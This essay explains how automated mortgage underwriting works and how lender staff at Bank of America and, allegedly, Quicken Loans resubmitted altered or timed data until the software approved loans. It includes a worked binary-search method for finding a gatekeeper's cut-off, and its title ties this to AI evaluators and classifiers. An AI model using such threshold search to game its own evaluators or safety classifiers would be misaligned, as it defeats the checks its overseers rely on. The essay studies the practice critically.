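# Repeated resubmission to automated gatekeepers, from mortgage underwriting to AI evaluators

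## How automated mortgage approval works

Repeated resubmission is the practice of sending the same case to a gatekeeper until it is approved. A gatekeeper is a computer program that must approve something before it can go ahead, and the submitter is whoever enters the case and benefits from approval. The practice became a problem in American mortgage lending in the 2000s, when staff at some lenders learned to change the figures in a loan application and resubmit it until the approval software accepted it. Artificial intelligence developers now rely on automated gatekeepers too, using models to score other models' answers, leaderboards to rank models, and classifiers to block harmful requests. The same submitter can try any of these many times. Court papers and bank records document the earlier mortgage case.

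### Who takes part in a mortgage

To buy a house, a borrower applies to a lender, usually through a loan officer, who collects the application and supporting documents. An underwriter at the lender then judges whether the risk is acceptable. A Duke University memo on the history of underwriting lists the traditional criteria as the "three Cs", which are credit (how the borrower has handled past debts), capacity (whether income covers the payments) and collateral (what the house is worth). Underwriters rely heavily on two ratios. The loan-to-value ratio divides the loan by the value of the property, and the debt-to-income ratio divides the borrower's monthly debt payments by monthly income.

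Lenders often pass the risk of default on to others. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress chartered to keep money flowing into housing, buy mortgages from lenders and package them into securities. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), part of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), instead insures lenders against default, using premiums that borrowers pay. In both cases, the organization that takes on the risk is not present when someone enters the application, so it protects itself with rules about which loans it will accept. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can also make a lender buy back a loan that broke those rules.

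Until the 1990s people applied the rules by hand. Most were "knockout" rules, such as maximum values for the two ratios, and a file that met them all was easy to decide. Marginal files called for judgment about, for example, whether a large down payment could make up for a heavy debt load. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019), a paper by three Federal Reserve economists, points out that defaults are rare, so a single underwriter seldom saw enough of them to learn from experience how one risk trades off against another. Manual review was also slow, which was much of the reason for building software. During the refinancing boom of 1992–93, an approved loan took two months to close on average, according to *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003), a paper by Freddie Mac staff.

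### The software

An automated underwriting system, or AUS, reads a loan application and returns a recommendation such as "accept" or "refer". Freddie Mac tried out its system, Loan Prospector, with a group of lenders in 1994 and released it in 1995; Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter followed a similar timetable. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) explains that Loan Prospector used statistical rules from the start, while early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual guidelines. Desktop Underwriter did not begin to apply very similar rules until around 1997. Lenders ran fewer than a quarter of eligible loans through either system in the first half of 1997, and just over 60 percent by 2001. In 2023 the two systems still handled about two-thirds of new American mortgages.

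An employee of the lender, or a broker, enters the income, assets, debts, house price and loan terms from the application form into the system. The credit history comes from the credit bureaus. *Subprime Markets, the Role of GSEs, and Risk-Based Pricing* (Temkin, Johnson and Levy, 2002), a study for HUD, lists the main things the systems then weigh: past delinquencies and other credit factors, the loan-to-value ratio, the type of property and the borrower's liquid reserves (savings that are easy to turn into cash).

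Both companies kept the exact weights secret. Freddie Mac's Gold Measure Worksheet, a single printed page from the mid-1990s, gives a fair idea of the arithmetic all the same. It assigns "risk units" to each feature of a loan, and a total of 15 or less meets Freddie Mac's standard. Foote and colleagues put three invented loans through it:

| Feature (risk units) | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
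| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| Credit score | over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | over 790 (−16) |
| Debt-to-income ratio | over 50.5% (+30) | below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Months of reserves | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | fixed (0) | fixed (0) | adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14, passes | 17, fails | 15, passes |

The total is a proxy score, a number that stands in for what the buyer of the loan cares about, which is whether the borrower will repay. The cut-off is 15. Loan C passes because of its savings. With two or three months of reserves instead of five, it would total 21 and fail, even if nothing else about the borrower changed.

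An AUS returns a short result. Loan Prospector returns "accept" if a loan needs no further manual underwriting. If a person must underwrite it, the result is "caution" for a conventional loan or "refer" for a government loan. Desktop Underwriter can accept a loan or return "refer", which sends it to a human underwriter. It can also return "refer with caution" for loans with a statistically greater credit risk, or "out of scope" for loans that its models do not cover.

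In 1998 and 1999, Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae produced versions of their scorecards for loans insured by FHA. *Mortgage Financing* (2006), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the two scorecards sometimes contradicted each other about the same borrower and that FHA could not find out how they weighted the variables. FHA therefore commissioned its own scorecard, TOTAL (Technology Open to Approved Lenders), and introduced it in 2004.

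TOTAL is a scorecard that other systems call. It is not an automated underwriting system (AUS), as HUD's *Underwriting with an Automated Underwriting System* (2015) states. HUD's *Developer's Guide For Total Scorecard* (2012) describes the process. Someone enters the loan into the lender's AUS, such as Desktop Underwriter or Loan Prospector, and requests a decision. The AUS pulls the borrower's credit, applies the eligibility rules and calls TOTAL. It then combines TOTAL's result with other criteria and gives the lender an answer.

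Inside TOTAL is a logit model, a standard statistical tool for yes/no outcomes. If P is the probability of default, the model takes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

where each x is a fact about the loan or the borrower and each b is a weight estimated from past loans. Here the past loans were ones that FHA had insured in 1992, of which 4,818 in the sample had ended in an insurance claim and 9,867 had not. A cut-off on the score amounts to a maximum acceptable probability of default. FHA set it so that TOTAL accepted 65 to 70 percent of applications and referred the rest.

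The developer's guide also lists every field that TOTAL reads, including the applicants' combined monthly income in whole dollars, the assets they will have left after closing, the loan amount, the monthly payment and the debt ratios. The guide's checks on these fields cover only their form. Income must be greater than zero, and assets after closing can be any value. The scorecard receives no pay slips or bank statements, so it relies on the lender to have looked at them and copied the figures honestly.

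### What a refer costs the lender

After a refer, a human underwriter can still approve the loan for reasons the software missed. Temkin and colleagues give the example of a severe illness that cut a borrower's income once and is unlikely to do so again. Under the policy in FHA's user guide for lenders, nobody loses the chance of an insured mortgage solely because of TOTAL's assessment.

This second look means more work and paperwork for the lender. FHA requires a bank statement for the most recent month if TOTAL accepts the loan, and for the two most recent months if TOTAL refers it. Borrowers must explain employment gaps longer than 60 days on an accepted loan and longer than 30 days on a referred one. A referred borrower must also explain late payments and court judgments that an accepted borrower need not, and must provide a 12-month rental history if the credit report does not cover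 rent. The underwriter may also reject the loan.

The dollar value of automated underwriting is harder to estimate. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) reported a Fannie Mae study which found that retail lenders saved about $1,300 a loan by using automated underwriting at the point of sale. Gates and colleagues cite a later Fannie Mae estimate of up to $1,500. Fannie Mae was selling the software, and its figures cover the gain from automation as a whole, so the cost of one refer may be quite different. One early customer told a trade journal in 1996 that Loan Prospector brought no apparent net saving after fees. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early adopters with similar lenders and found that the time from application to closing fell by only about four days.

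Still, lenders had an incentive to seek an accept rather than a refer, because an accept was cheaper and faster. This mattered most in refinancing booms, when underwriters were scarce. Gates and colleagues quote a Bank of America executive who worried about "many manual processes eating around profitability" if lenders did not put as many borrowers as possible through the software.

### How well the systems predicted default

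Automated approval would have been of little use to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or FHA if the software had picked bad loans. The best early evidence indicates that it picked much better loans than people did.

The evidence comes from an unplanned comparison of worksheet scoring with human underwriting. In 1995 Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender under a program for lower-income borrowers, and its quality-control staff then found that the loans looked riskier than its guidelines allowed. Freddie Mac scored 700 of them with the Gold Measure Worksheet, which took a few hours, and found about half good enough to buy. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. They also passed about half, but these were largely different loans from the ones the worksheet had passed.

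Freddie Mac then waited to see which borrowers repaid their loans. Over the first three years, loans that had failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that had passed, and fell 30 days behind at nine times the rate. Loans that the underwriters had failed did about as well as those they had passed. John Straka, whose account Foote and colleagues retell, judged the six months of human review "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

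Gates and colleagues ran the same loans through the 1995 and 2000 versions of Loan Prospector. Loans that the 1995 version accepted but the underwriters rejected, about 21 percent of the sample, later fell 90 days behind at one-fifth of the average rate. Loans that the underwriters accepted but the 1995 version would have referred to a person, about 28 percent, fell 90 days behind at 1.75 times the average rate. The 2000 version accepted 87 percent of the sample, compared with the underwriters' 52 percent, yet its accepted loans had a lower delinquency rate, at 0.70 times the average compared with 1.04 for theirs.

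The data cover one batch of loans from one lender, and Freddie Mac's own staff did much of the analysis. The gap is large enough that I would need much stronger reasons than these to doubt its direction.

 

The sample is narrow, but the difference in outcomes is too large to be explained by chance or by who employed the analysts.

More importantly for what follows, the experiment tested Loan Prospector only on data that nobody had shaped to satisfy it. The loans dated from 1993 and 1994, and people had underwritten them by hand. The Duke University memo likewise reports that the models beat human underwriters, provided the borrower's information was entered accurately.

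GAO also had doubts about the data used to develop TOTAL. The loans were 12 years old by the time TOTAL went into use, and FHA had agreed to insure all of them, so the data left out applications that FHA had rejected. HUD answered that, in samples from 1992, 1996 and 1997, TOTAL had distinguished well between loans that led to insurance claims and loans that did not. Those results reasonably support its accuracy on ordinary files from the 1990s, but they do not show how well it handles files that somebody has adjusted to pass.

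### Why lenders submit a loan more than once

Lenders often have honest reasons to resubmit a mortgage application, so forbidding second attempts isn't simple. A mortgage takes weeks, and the facts can change in that time. For example, an interest rate may rise before closing, a spouse may join the application, or an appraiser may value the house below its price.

FHA requires a lender to resubmit a loan when borrowers join or leave the application, income or reserves fall, the sales price, mortgage terms or valuation change, or the lender discovers anything else that would hurt the borrower's ability to repay. The lender must also resubmit an accepted loan if a debt of more than $100 a month turns up that the automated underwriting system did not consider, this time with the debt included. Most of these rules keep lenders from relying on an acceptance based on outdated information. But FHA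 also allows lenders to resubmit a loan to get a better result. For instance, a loan can come back as "approve/ineligible" because the amount exceeds the legal maximum, and FHA's guide tells the lender that it may need to correct the problem and resubmit.

The software makes resubmission easy. *Submitting for an Underwriting Recommendation*, Fannie Mae's instructions for users, describes a "preliminary findings" option that lets brokers see results before they commit the loan to a lender. A broker who marks a submission as "interim" keeps control of the data and can still change it afterwards.

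Agency guidelines generally don't limit how many times a lender can submit a loan to an automated underwriting system (AUS), according to *Limits to Running AUS Transactions* (George, 2014), a reply to a trade magazine reader's question. Lenders often rerun loans even after closing to make corrections. George, who worked for a compliance firm, added that many resubmissions might be a red flag that a lender is manipulating the data to get an approval, and advised staff to write a note explaining each one. The number of submissions alone reveals little, since six may reflect either a borrower with complicated finances or a dishonest loan officer.

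### Three ways from no to yes

Suppose a loan gets a "refer" on Monday and an "accept" on Friday. Three quite different things could have caused the change.

The resubmission may have corrected an error in the data. Say a processor typed a monthly income of $3,400 when the pay slip says $4,300. The refer result was a mistake about this borrower, and the second attempt fixes it. A gatekeeper that didn't allow resubmissions would make less accurate decisions.

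It may have been luck. Luck needs a noisy gatekeeper, one that can give different answers to the same case. Call p the chance that it wrongly says yes to a bad case on any one try, which is a false acceptance. If the tries are independent, the chance that it correctly refuses k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a gatekeeper has a 5 percent chance of wrongly approving a case on each try, and the tries are independent, the submitter has a 51 percent chance of getting approved within 14 tries and an 87 percent chance within 40, even if the case never improves. If the gatekeeper instead makes the same decision about the same case every time, resubmitting it doesn't raise the chance of approval.

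An AUS is close to that extreme because it is deterministic. With small exceptions, if a loan gets a refer, submitting the same figures 40 times will produce 40 refers. A fresh credit report can change the inputs, and a new version of the scorecard can change the rule; HUD released four versions of TOTAL between March and July 2012. Before 2004, a lender whose FHA borrower failed one company's scorecard could also try the other company's. GAO found that the two did disagree, but this gave the lender only two chances at approval.

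The remaining route is threshold search: resubmission with trial values to learn what the gatekeeper needs for a yes. It works best against a deterministic system, because every answer is reliable. Imagine a borrower whose loan gets a refer with a monthly income of $3,000 and would get an accept with $5,000. The loan officer wants the smallest income that passes, to the nearest $10, and leaves every other field alone. Trying $3,010, then $3,020 and so on could take some 200 submissions. Halving the range each time takes about eight. If the true minimum is $4,270, the search runs like this:

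| Submission | Income entered | Answer | The minimum must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | refer | above $4,000, up to $5,000 |
| 2 | $4,500 | accept | above $4,000, up to $4,500 |
| 3 | $4,250 | refer | above $4,250, up to $4,500 |
| 4 | $4,370 | accept | above $4,250, up to $4,370 |
| 5 | $4,310 | accept | above $4,250, up to $4,310 |
| 6 | $4,280 | accept | above $4,250, up to $4,280 |
| 7 | $4,260 | refer | $4,270 or $4,280 |
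| 8 | $4,270 | accept | $4,270 |

Each yes or no removes about half of the remaining candidates, so the number of submissions grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For 200 candidates, log₂ 200 is about 7.6, so the search takes eight submissions. Finding the minimum to the nearest dollar means 2,000 candidates but only 11 submissions. The method assumes that every income above the minimum also passes, as one would expect with a scorecard.

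The loan officer can do all this without knowing the formula's weights. The search finds the cut-off for this one borrower, which is all the loan officer needs. It does not reveal the formulas themselves, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept secret even from FHA. It also works only on the fields that someone types in. The credit history comes from outside, so income and assets are the natural fields to change.

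Searching for values that pass can be honest. A loan officer may try several loan amounts to find the largest one the system approves, and the borrower can then take out that loan. Income is different because the borrower can't choose it. If $4,270 stays in the application when the borrower earns $3,600, the approval is based on a false income. Bank of America later admitted to broadly similar conduct, and the government alleged it against Quicken Loans.

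In the loan file, the result is hard to distinguish from a correction. FHA requires the lender to file the feedback document it based its decision on, typically the one from the last submission. An insurer that opened the file would see an income of $4,270 and an accept, as it would if a processor had fixed a typing error. To tell the two apart, the insurer would need the pay slip or the attempt history, which is the record of every submission for that loan, including the ones that failed.

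## Bank of America's admissions and the Quicken Loans complaint

Records of repeated loan submissions rarely leave a lender's own systems. Parts of two lenders' records became public after federal investigators examined large FHA lenders and quoted staff notes on individual loans. Bank of America acknowledged in 2014 that its underwriters had changed applicants' data and resubmitted loans, in some cases more than twenty times. In 2015 the government accused Quicken Loans staff of entering hypothetical figures to find out what the underwriting software required. Quicken has long denied wrongdoing, and a judge dismissed that part of the case two years later. Both cases ended in settlements, so the evidence was never tested at trial.

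### What the lender signed

Both companies were direct endorsement lenders, meaning they could approve a loan for FHA insurance before anyone at FHA had seen the file. If the borrower defaulted, FHA paid the holder of the mortgage the outstanding balance and related costs. Loretta Lynch, a federal prosecutor, called the bank a "gatekeeper entrusted with the authority to commit government funds" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bank of America to Pay $16.65 Billion in Historic Justice Department Settlement*. The bank was also a submitter, since its staff entered the figures that FHA's scorecard, TOTAL, evaluated.

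Instead of a review, FHA relied on a signed certification for each loan, worded according to whether the software returned an accept or a refer. After a refer, an underwriter had to certify having personally reviewed the credit application and supporting documents and used due diligence. After an accept, the lender certified the "integrity of the data" it had supplied, the loan's eligibility and an underwriter's review of the appraisal. An accept therefore meant that the lender vouched for its data instead of having an underwriter judge the borrower. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint and Jury Demand*, which opened the Quicken case in April 2015, cites FHA's user guide, under which integrity means that the data must be true, complete and accurate.

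This promise covered the data behind the final answer. Lenders did not have to state how many times they had submitted the loan or what other figures they had tried, so a loan that passed on the fortieth attempt carried the same certification as one that passed on the first.

The certifications mattered in court because the False Claims Act makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or knowingly makes a false statement that is material to one. For an FHA lender, the false statement is the certification, and the claim for money follows when the borrower defaults. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty that then ran from $5,500 to $11,000 for each violation.

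"Knowingly" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. A statement is material if it could influence the payment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The False Claims Act & Federal Housing Administration Lending* assured lenders that honest mistakes and trivial breaches do not create liability. The government must therefore show both that something was false and that the lender had a culpable state of mind. Some of the loans the government chose as examples in the Quicken case appeared to meet only one of these requirements.

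### Bank of America and CLUES

Bank of America ran FHA applications through the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), named after a mortgage lender the bank acquired in 2008. CLUES connected to TOTAL and rated each loan "accept" or "refer".

The admission about CLUES is a small part of a $16.65 billion settlement that the bank agreed to in August 2014, which the Justice Department described as its largest civil settlement with a single entity. Much of it concerned mortgage-backed securities. Kirkland (2014), in *Final Civil Action*, a memorandum from the office of HUD's inspector general, puts the FHA share at $800 million and dates the loans from May 2009 to March 2012. A 2012 settlement had already released the bank from many claims over older FHA loans, so the FHA admissions describe only the years after the housing crash.

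As part of the settlement, the bank acknowledged a statement of facts, which says that staff sometimes changed an FHA applicant's financial information and resubmitted the loan to CLUES several times to get an accept. In at least one instance an underwriter tried more than forty times, and in other cases underwriters regularly changed the data and resubmitted more than twenty times. One of them wrote in a case note that she was trying to "trick" the system into an accept.

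The bank thus acknowledged both the number of attempts and their purpose. Correcting typing errors could explain some of the changes, but not attempts to trick the system.

A search that halves the range of possible incomes each time needs only about eight submissions to find one borrower's minimum income, so an underwriter who made more than forty was probably changing several fields at once, or guessing. The bank did not acknowledge any particular method, so this is an inference.

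The statement does not identify the fields that staff changed, how many of the loans eventually got an accept, or whether the final figures were false. The last omission is crucial. Even if an underwriter tried forty combinations, the certification of data integrity was true if the final figures matched the borrower's documents, but false if they included income the borrower did not earn.

The bank did acknowledge other failures that would put bad data into an application. It had not verified some borrowers' income, had under-reported debts, and had sometimes miscalculated income. The statement does not connect these failures to the resubmitted loans or describe any of its three sample loans as resubmitted. One of the three was a $156,491 refinancing of a 24-year-old mobile home. The borrower was already behind on the old loan and made only two payments on the new one. Another borrower had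 opened the relevant bank account twelve days before closing on a loan of $314,204, and made only four payments.

Kirkland's memorandum lists eleven kinds of conduct that the bank acknowledged, and resubmission to CLUES is not among them. The investigators seem to have cared most about ordinary underwriting failures, such as missing documents and unverified income. The passage on CLUES is good evidence that the practice existed at a major lender and that at least one underwriter understood what she was doing, but it is weak evidence of how much damage the practice did.

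### Why a ban on reverse engineering did not help

Lenders that used TOTAL had to certify that they would not "disassemble, decompile, reverse engineer, derive or otherwise reproduce" any of its code or algorithm. This protected the secret formula but did little to stop staff from learning how TOTAL behaved. Without copying any code, an underwriter could raise the income figure on the ordinary data-entry screen and watch the answer change.

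Finding a cut-off arguably "derives" part of the algorithm, but a single search reveals little. If the score is a weighted sum of n facts about a loan, the cases exactly at the cut-off form a flat surface in n dimensions, and determining that surface takes n independent points. Searching for one borrower's minimum income yields one point, so anyone who wanted the formula would have to combine searches across many loans. The statement of facts includes the ban on reverse engineering but contains no accusation that the bank broke it.

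Another FHA rule, Mortgagee Letter 2005-15, came closer to addressing the problem. Lenders did not have to score a loan again if the cash reserves, income, or tax and insurance escrows (money set aside each month for those bills) they documented differed slightly from the figures they had entered earlier. FHA also warned lenders against "willfully manipulating these application variables" to obtain an accept.

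The warning appears in a notice about tolerances for three kinds of data, but it sounds like a ban on threshold search. The government later presented it as one, and the warning's scope became one of the main disputes in the Quicken case.

### What the government alleged against Quicken

Quicken Loans, a Detroit lender that took applications by phone and online, originated about 246,000 FHA loans between mid-2007 and the end of 2011. The complaint accuses it of asking appraisers for specific higher values, granting exceptions to FHA's rules, miscalculating income, and manipulating data while ignoring signs that borrowers could not pay. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Lawsuit Alleging that Quicken Loans Improperly Originated and Underwrote* notes that all of these were allegations and that nobody had determined liability.

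The government began its account of the manipulation with pay. Each underwriter allegedly received a "Base Bonus Amount" that depended on the number of loans he or she approved. Work on a rejected loan did not count. Underwriters who gave final approval could also earn an "Efficiency Bonus", which divided the units they had approved by the hours they had worked:

efficiency = units approved / hours worked

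An underwriter who approves 20 units in 40 hours has a ratio of 0.50. If she then spends four hours on a difficult file and rejects it, her ratio falls to 0.45 (20/44). She would have protected her bonus better by finding a way to approve the file or by examining it less closely. FHA prohibited commissions for underwriters for this reason.

According to the complaint, Quicken also set production targets and warned underwriters who missed them. Its chief executive, Bill Emerson, allegedly wrote that he did not think the company removed underwriters for poor quality. The government told the court it was not alleging that the bonus scheme by itself gave rise to any false claims, so the judge did not rule on the scheme.

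United Shore, another FHA lender, similarly admitted that it pressured underwriters to approve loans and used a formula that tied their pay to the percentage of loans they approved, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Shore Financial Services LLC Agrees to Pay $48 Million*. This makes it credible that the incentive was a feature of the industry, though it does not prove that Quicken had it.

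The complaint also alleges that Quicken employees entered hypothetical data into the underwriting software to learn the minimum amount of some variable, such as assets or income, that TOTAL needed for an accept, which is a clear case of threshold search. They also allegedly chose when to verify a figure, for example by obtaining a bank statement when they knew the borrower's balance was unusually high.

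The government alleged that once underwriting software had accepted a loan, Quicken often ignored warning signs elsewhere in the file. In one email, the company's quality control director asked how much further thought an approved file needed and described a borrower whose debts were growing quickly. The director of FHA operations replied that "we would still approve".

### The Minnesota loan

One of the complaint's ten example loans illustrates the alleged data manipulation. The loan financed a house in Minnesota and closed around September 16, 2008. The complaint's account of it is based largely on Quicken's "Loan Journal Notes", in which staff recorded their dealings with the borrower.

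An employee first entered hypothetical data to find out how much in assets the borrower would need for an accept. The borrower had less than that, so Quicken allegedly waited to verify her balance until the day her paycheck arrived, when it was highest. The loan received an accept, and Quicken certified the integrity of the data.

Other information in the file suggested the opposite. Her bank statements showed overdrafts in several months. During the application, she asked Quicken to refund her $400 application fee so she could feed her family. Her deposit on the house was a $200 check from someone the file did not identify.

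The loan also had a problem unrelated to the payday balance. The borrower was already renting the house, and FHA capped loans for sales from landlord to tenant at 85 percent of the property's value unless the lender had written evidence that the tenant had rented from that landlord for the previous six months. The file contained no such evidence, and the loan came to 95.40 percent.

She made five payments before falling behind. FHA eventually paid an insurance claim of $93,955.19.

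The sequence from trial entry to default does not show that the payday balance caused the loss. Without that balance, TOTAL would presumably have returned a refer, and a human underwriter could still have approved the loan. But the underwriter would have had to certify that they had personally reviewed the file, including the overdrafts and the fee refund, and that requirement might have been enough to stop the loan. Applying the rental rule would probably have stopped it too, because a borrower who struggled to find a $400 fee was unlikely to find another 10 percent of the price.

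Without Quicken's notes, a reviewer would have seen only a genuine bank balance and an accept.

### True figures and false ones

In March 2017 Judge Mark Goldsmith of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled on Quicken's request to dismiss the case. At this stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. His *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part* allowed most of the case to continue but dismissed the claim of data manipulation.

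The judge reasoned that the government had cited no FHA rule that prohibited waiting for a paycheck before entering a borrower's assets or that required an average balance. Mortgagee Letter 2005-15 named three variables, but the complaint did not allege that Quicken had manipulated any of them in this loan, or that a bank balance fell within one of them. It also did not allege that the asset figure was untrue, incomplete or inaccurate when the underwriter entered it.

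The Minnesota loan stayed in the case for a different reason. Quicken had certified the integrity of its data without the written rental history required for a loan of that size, and the judge found that this could be a false certification.

Two other example loans help to show where the line fell. Both concerned income.

| Loan | Alleged problem with the data | Evidence that staff knew | Ruling on the example |
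|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Monthly income of $3,293.33, when the documents supported at most $2,700 | None beyond the error itself | Not enough alone; could be a mistake |
| Pennsylvania | Unverified pension income, omitted condominium fees and an omitted $2,042 monthly mortgage payment | So many obvious errors that they suggested recklessness | Enough to proceed |
| Minnesota, asset figure | None; the balance was real | Notes of a trial entry and a wait for payday | Dismissed |

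The False Claims Act requires both falsity and knowledge, and the Connecticut and Minnesota examples each showed only one. The Connecticut figure was 22 percent too high, but nothing showed that the underwriter knew. In Minnesota, the notes suggested a deliberate effort to get an accept, but the number was correct.

The decision on the payday balance is a reasonable reading of FHA's rules, though it may partly reflect how the government wrote its complaint. Money left in a bank account after closing would seem to count toward cash reserves, one of the three variables in the 2005 letter. The complaint alleged in general terms that employees knew the timed balances did not fully represent borrowers' finances, but it did not allege this about the Minnesota figure in particular.

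A true figure can still mislead a scorecard. Imagine a borrower who receives $1,500 on payday and spends it evenly until nothing is left on the eve of the next one. On a randomly chosen day her account holds $750 on average. On payday it holds $1,500. If she also has savings of S, choosing the day multiplies her apparent assets by

(S + 1,500) / (S + 750)

The factor is 2 for a borrower with no savings and about 1.13 for one with $5,000. Selective timing therefore helps most when the borrower has the least money in reserve, which is also when an accurate figure matters most to the scorecard's result.

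The scorecard's weights come from past loans, and the balances recorded for those loans depend on which days the lenders happened to check. If those were mostly ordinary days, a past borrower with a recorded balance of $1,500 usually kept about that much in the bank. The imagined borrower has the same recorded balance but keeps only half as much, so the score will be too favorable even though the recorded balance is accurate.

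Timed data is also harder to detect than false data. An inflated income contradicts the borrower's pay slip, but a payday balance matches the bank's records. The reviewer would need statements from several dates or the attempt history to notice the problem. There may also be no rule against a lender picking a good day, whereas entering a false income breaks an existing rule.

A loan officer could use the same trial entries honestly by telling a borrower that she needs another $800 in savings and should come back in the spring. If she saves the money, both her score and her ability to pay improve. Waiting for payday or typing in money she does not have raises her score without improving her finances, and typing in false savings is also dishonest.

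### Quicken's reply and the settlement

Quicken sued the Justice Department and HUD on April 17, 2015, six days before the government sued Quicken. In *The Nation's Highest Ranked Lender in FHA Loan Quality Seeks Relief* (2015), the company accused the Justice Department of demanding public admissions that were "blatantly false". Judge Goldsmith dismissed Quicken's suit on December 31, 2015, according to the docket in Justia's *Quicken Loans Incorporated v. United States of America et al*. The government's case began in Washington and moved to his court in Michigan in 2016.

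One of Quicken's two factual arguments was that the government had chosen its evidence selectively. On the day of the complaint, Quicken Loans objected that the government had built its case on fragments of a handful of emails, although the company had handed over 85,000 documents. Quicken's lawsuit also claimed, according to Mortgage Daily, that the department had reviewed only 55 "cherry-picked" loans out of 246,000, or about one in 4,500.

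The objection is a good one against claims about how often Quicken did these things. Investigators who look for bad loans will find them, and the proportion of bad loans in such a sample is weak evidence about the rest. The objection is a weaker answer to the Minnesota example, because selecting that loan does not change what the notes allegedly recorded about it.

Quicken also argued that its loans performed well. It had the lowest default rate of any large FHA lender by FHA's public measure, which compares a lender's default rate with that of FHA's whole portfolio. The company expected the government to collect $5.7 billion more in premiums than it paid in claims on Quicken's loans from 2007 to 2013.

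A low default rate is evidence that the company did not approve just anyone. Staff could still have pushed particular applications over the cut-off, because such loans could be a small, risky fraction of a good portfolio. The comparison is also with other FHA lenders, several of which admitted to serious underwriting failures.

Quicken argued that the 2005 letter did not clearly prohibit what the complaint described, and that nobody had alleged the data were incorrect. The judge largely agreed. Quicken was not admitting that its staff ran trial entries, because a company asking a judge to dismiss a case argues on the assumption that the allegations are true and can dispute them later.

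After mediation, Quicken agreed in June 2019 to pay $32.5 million to settle the case, according to *Final Civil Action*, another memorandum from HUD's inspector general (Thomas, 2019). Quicken did not admit liability, and the government did not concede that its claims lacked a basis. The sum included $25.5 million for any losses the government may have incurred and $7 million in interest, according to MBA NewsLink's *Quicken, HUD Settle Lawsuit*. The judge made no findings against the company and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the government could not bring it again. Emerson, by then vice chairman, told HousingWire that "we did nothing wrong".

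### How often it happened, and what it cost

Neither case produced an estimate of how common the practice was. Bank of America acknowledged that staff "sometimes" changed data and resubmitted, and used "regularly" to describe the attempts in an unstated number of other cases. It also acknowledged that samples of its FHA loans had unacceptable rates of serious defects, but gave no rate for resubmission. The Quicken complaint alleges that employees "repeatedly" took steps to get around TOTAL, and supports this with a detailed account of one loan.

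The government told the court that 61 percent of the Quicken mortgages reviewed each month had underwriting defects that Quicken itself labeled "unacceptable" or "major". This percentage does not show the share of loans on which staff searched for a passing figure, because it covers defects of every kind, including the "major" ones that Quicken's rating scale classed as acceptable.

The Justice Department's accounts of the cases it settled with SunTrust, MetLife Home Loans and First Tennessee describe ineligible loans and managers who knew of high defect rates, but they do not mention repeated submissions. The practice may have been rare at those lenders, or investigators may have examined finished loan files, which show little trace of repeated submissions that ended in approval.

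The loss figures are just as broad. Of Bank of America's $800 million, $437.6 million went to the FHA insurance fund, which, according to Kirkland, receives the part of a settlement that represents FHA's actual damages. But that amount was negotiated for all the underwriting failures together. According to the Quicken complaint, by March 2015 HUD had paid more than half a billion dollars in claims on at least 3,885 loans from the period, and over 8,300 more loans, with about $1.1 billion outstanding, were at least 60 days late.

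Those 3,885 loans are about 1.6 percent of the 246,000 that Quicken originated, and they include defaults from every cause. Some borrowers would have lost a job or fallen ill after applying honestly, and the period included the worst housing market in decades. The government alleged improper underwriting in only "hundreds" of loans, most of which it did not describe. To isolate the losses from threshold search, a researcher would need the submission records and later defaults for a lender's whole portfolio, and a comparison group of similar loans that passed the first time.

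## A European bank that kept every scoring attempt

One European bank's records come close to allowing such a comparison. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained 242,011 consumer loan applications from a major bank, along with every attempt loan officers made to get each one approved, and looked at which borrowers defaulted. The loans averaged €13,700, much less than most mortgages. But the officers, like the underwriters at Bank of America, could enter different figures if they did not like the software's answer.

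### How the bank decided

The applications came from more than 1,000 branches between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and the software returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The rating combined five scores: one from an outside credit bureau, one based on personal traits such as age and sex, two based on the customer's existing accounts and loans at the bank, and a financial score that summarized income, costs, assets and liabilities. Like TOTAL, the software used a logit model. It converted the sum of the five scores into a probability of default, so a better financial score could make up for a poor credit history. The financial score was also the easiest for an officer to change, since she typed in the figures behind it.

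If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the software rejected the application. The officer could not override the rejection or argue that the customer was a special case. Unlike a "refer" in the American systems, a failing rating at this bank was final unless the officer changed the figures and resubmitted the application.

Officers had good reason to rescore applications. They could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their fixed salary, depending on how much they lent and on what terms. Defaults did not affect the bonus, and another unit took over each loan once the bank had made it. Moving an application from just below the cut-off to just above it earned the whole fee, while improving a passing application by one notch added only about 5 percent of the average fee. The bank also ranked its officers against one another at least once a week.

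Cheating carried some risk because officers had to file documents such as a salary certificate with each loan agreement, and the bank's risk managers checked a random sample of them. But nobody checked every loan before the bank granted it.

The bank's official systems kept only the last attempt for each application and deleted the rest. One risk management system archived every attempt, but the risk managers had rarely used it. The loan officers generally did not know about the archive, so they had no reason to hide their attempts. The archive held 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application. Most applications needed only one, and the highest number was 69.

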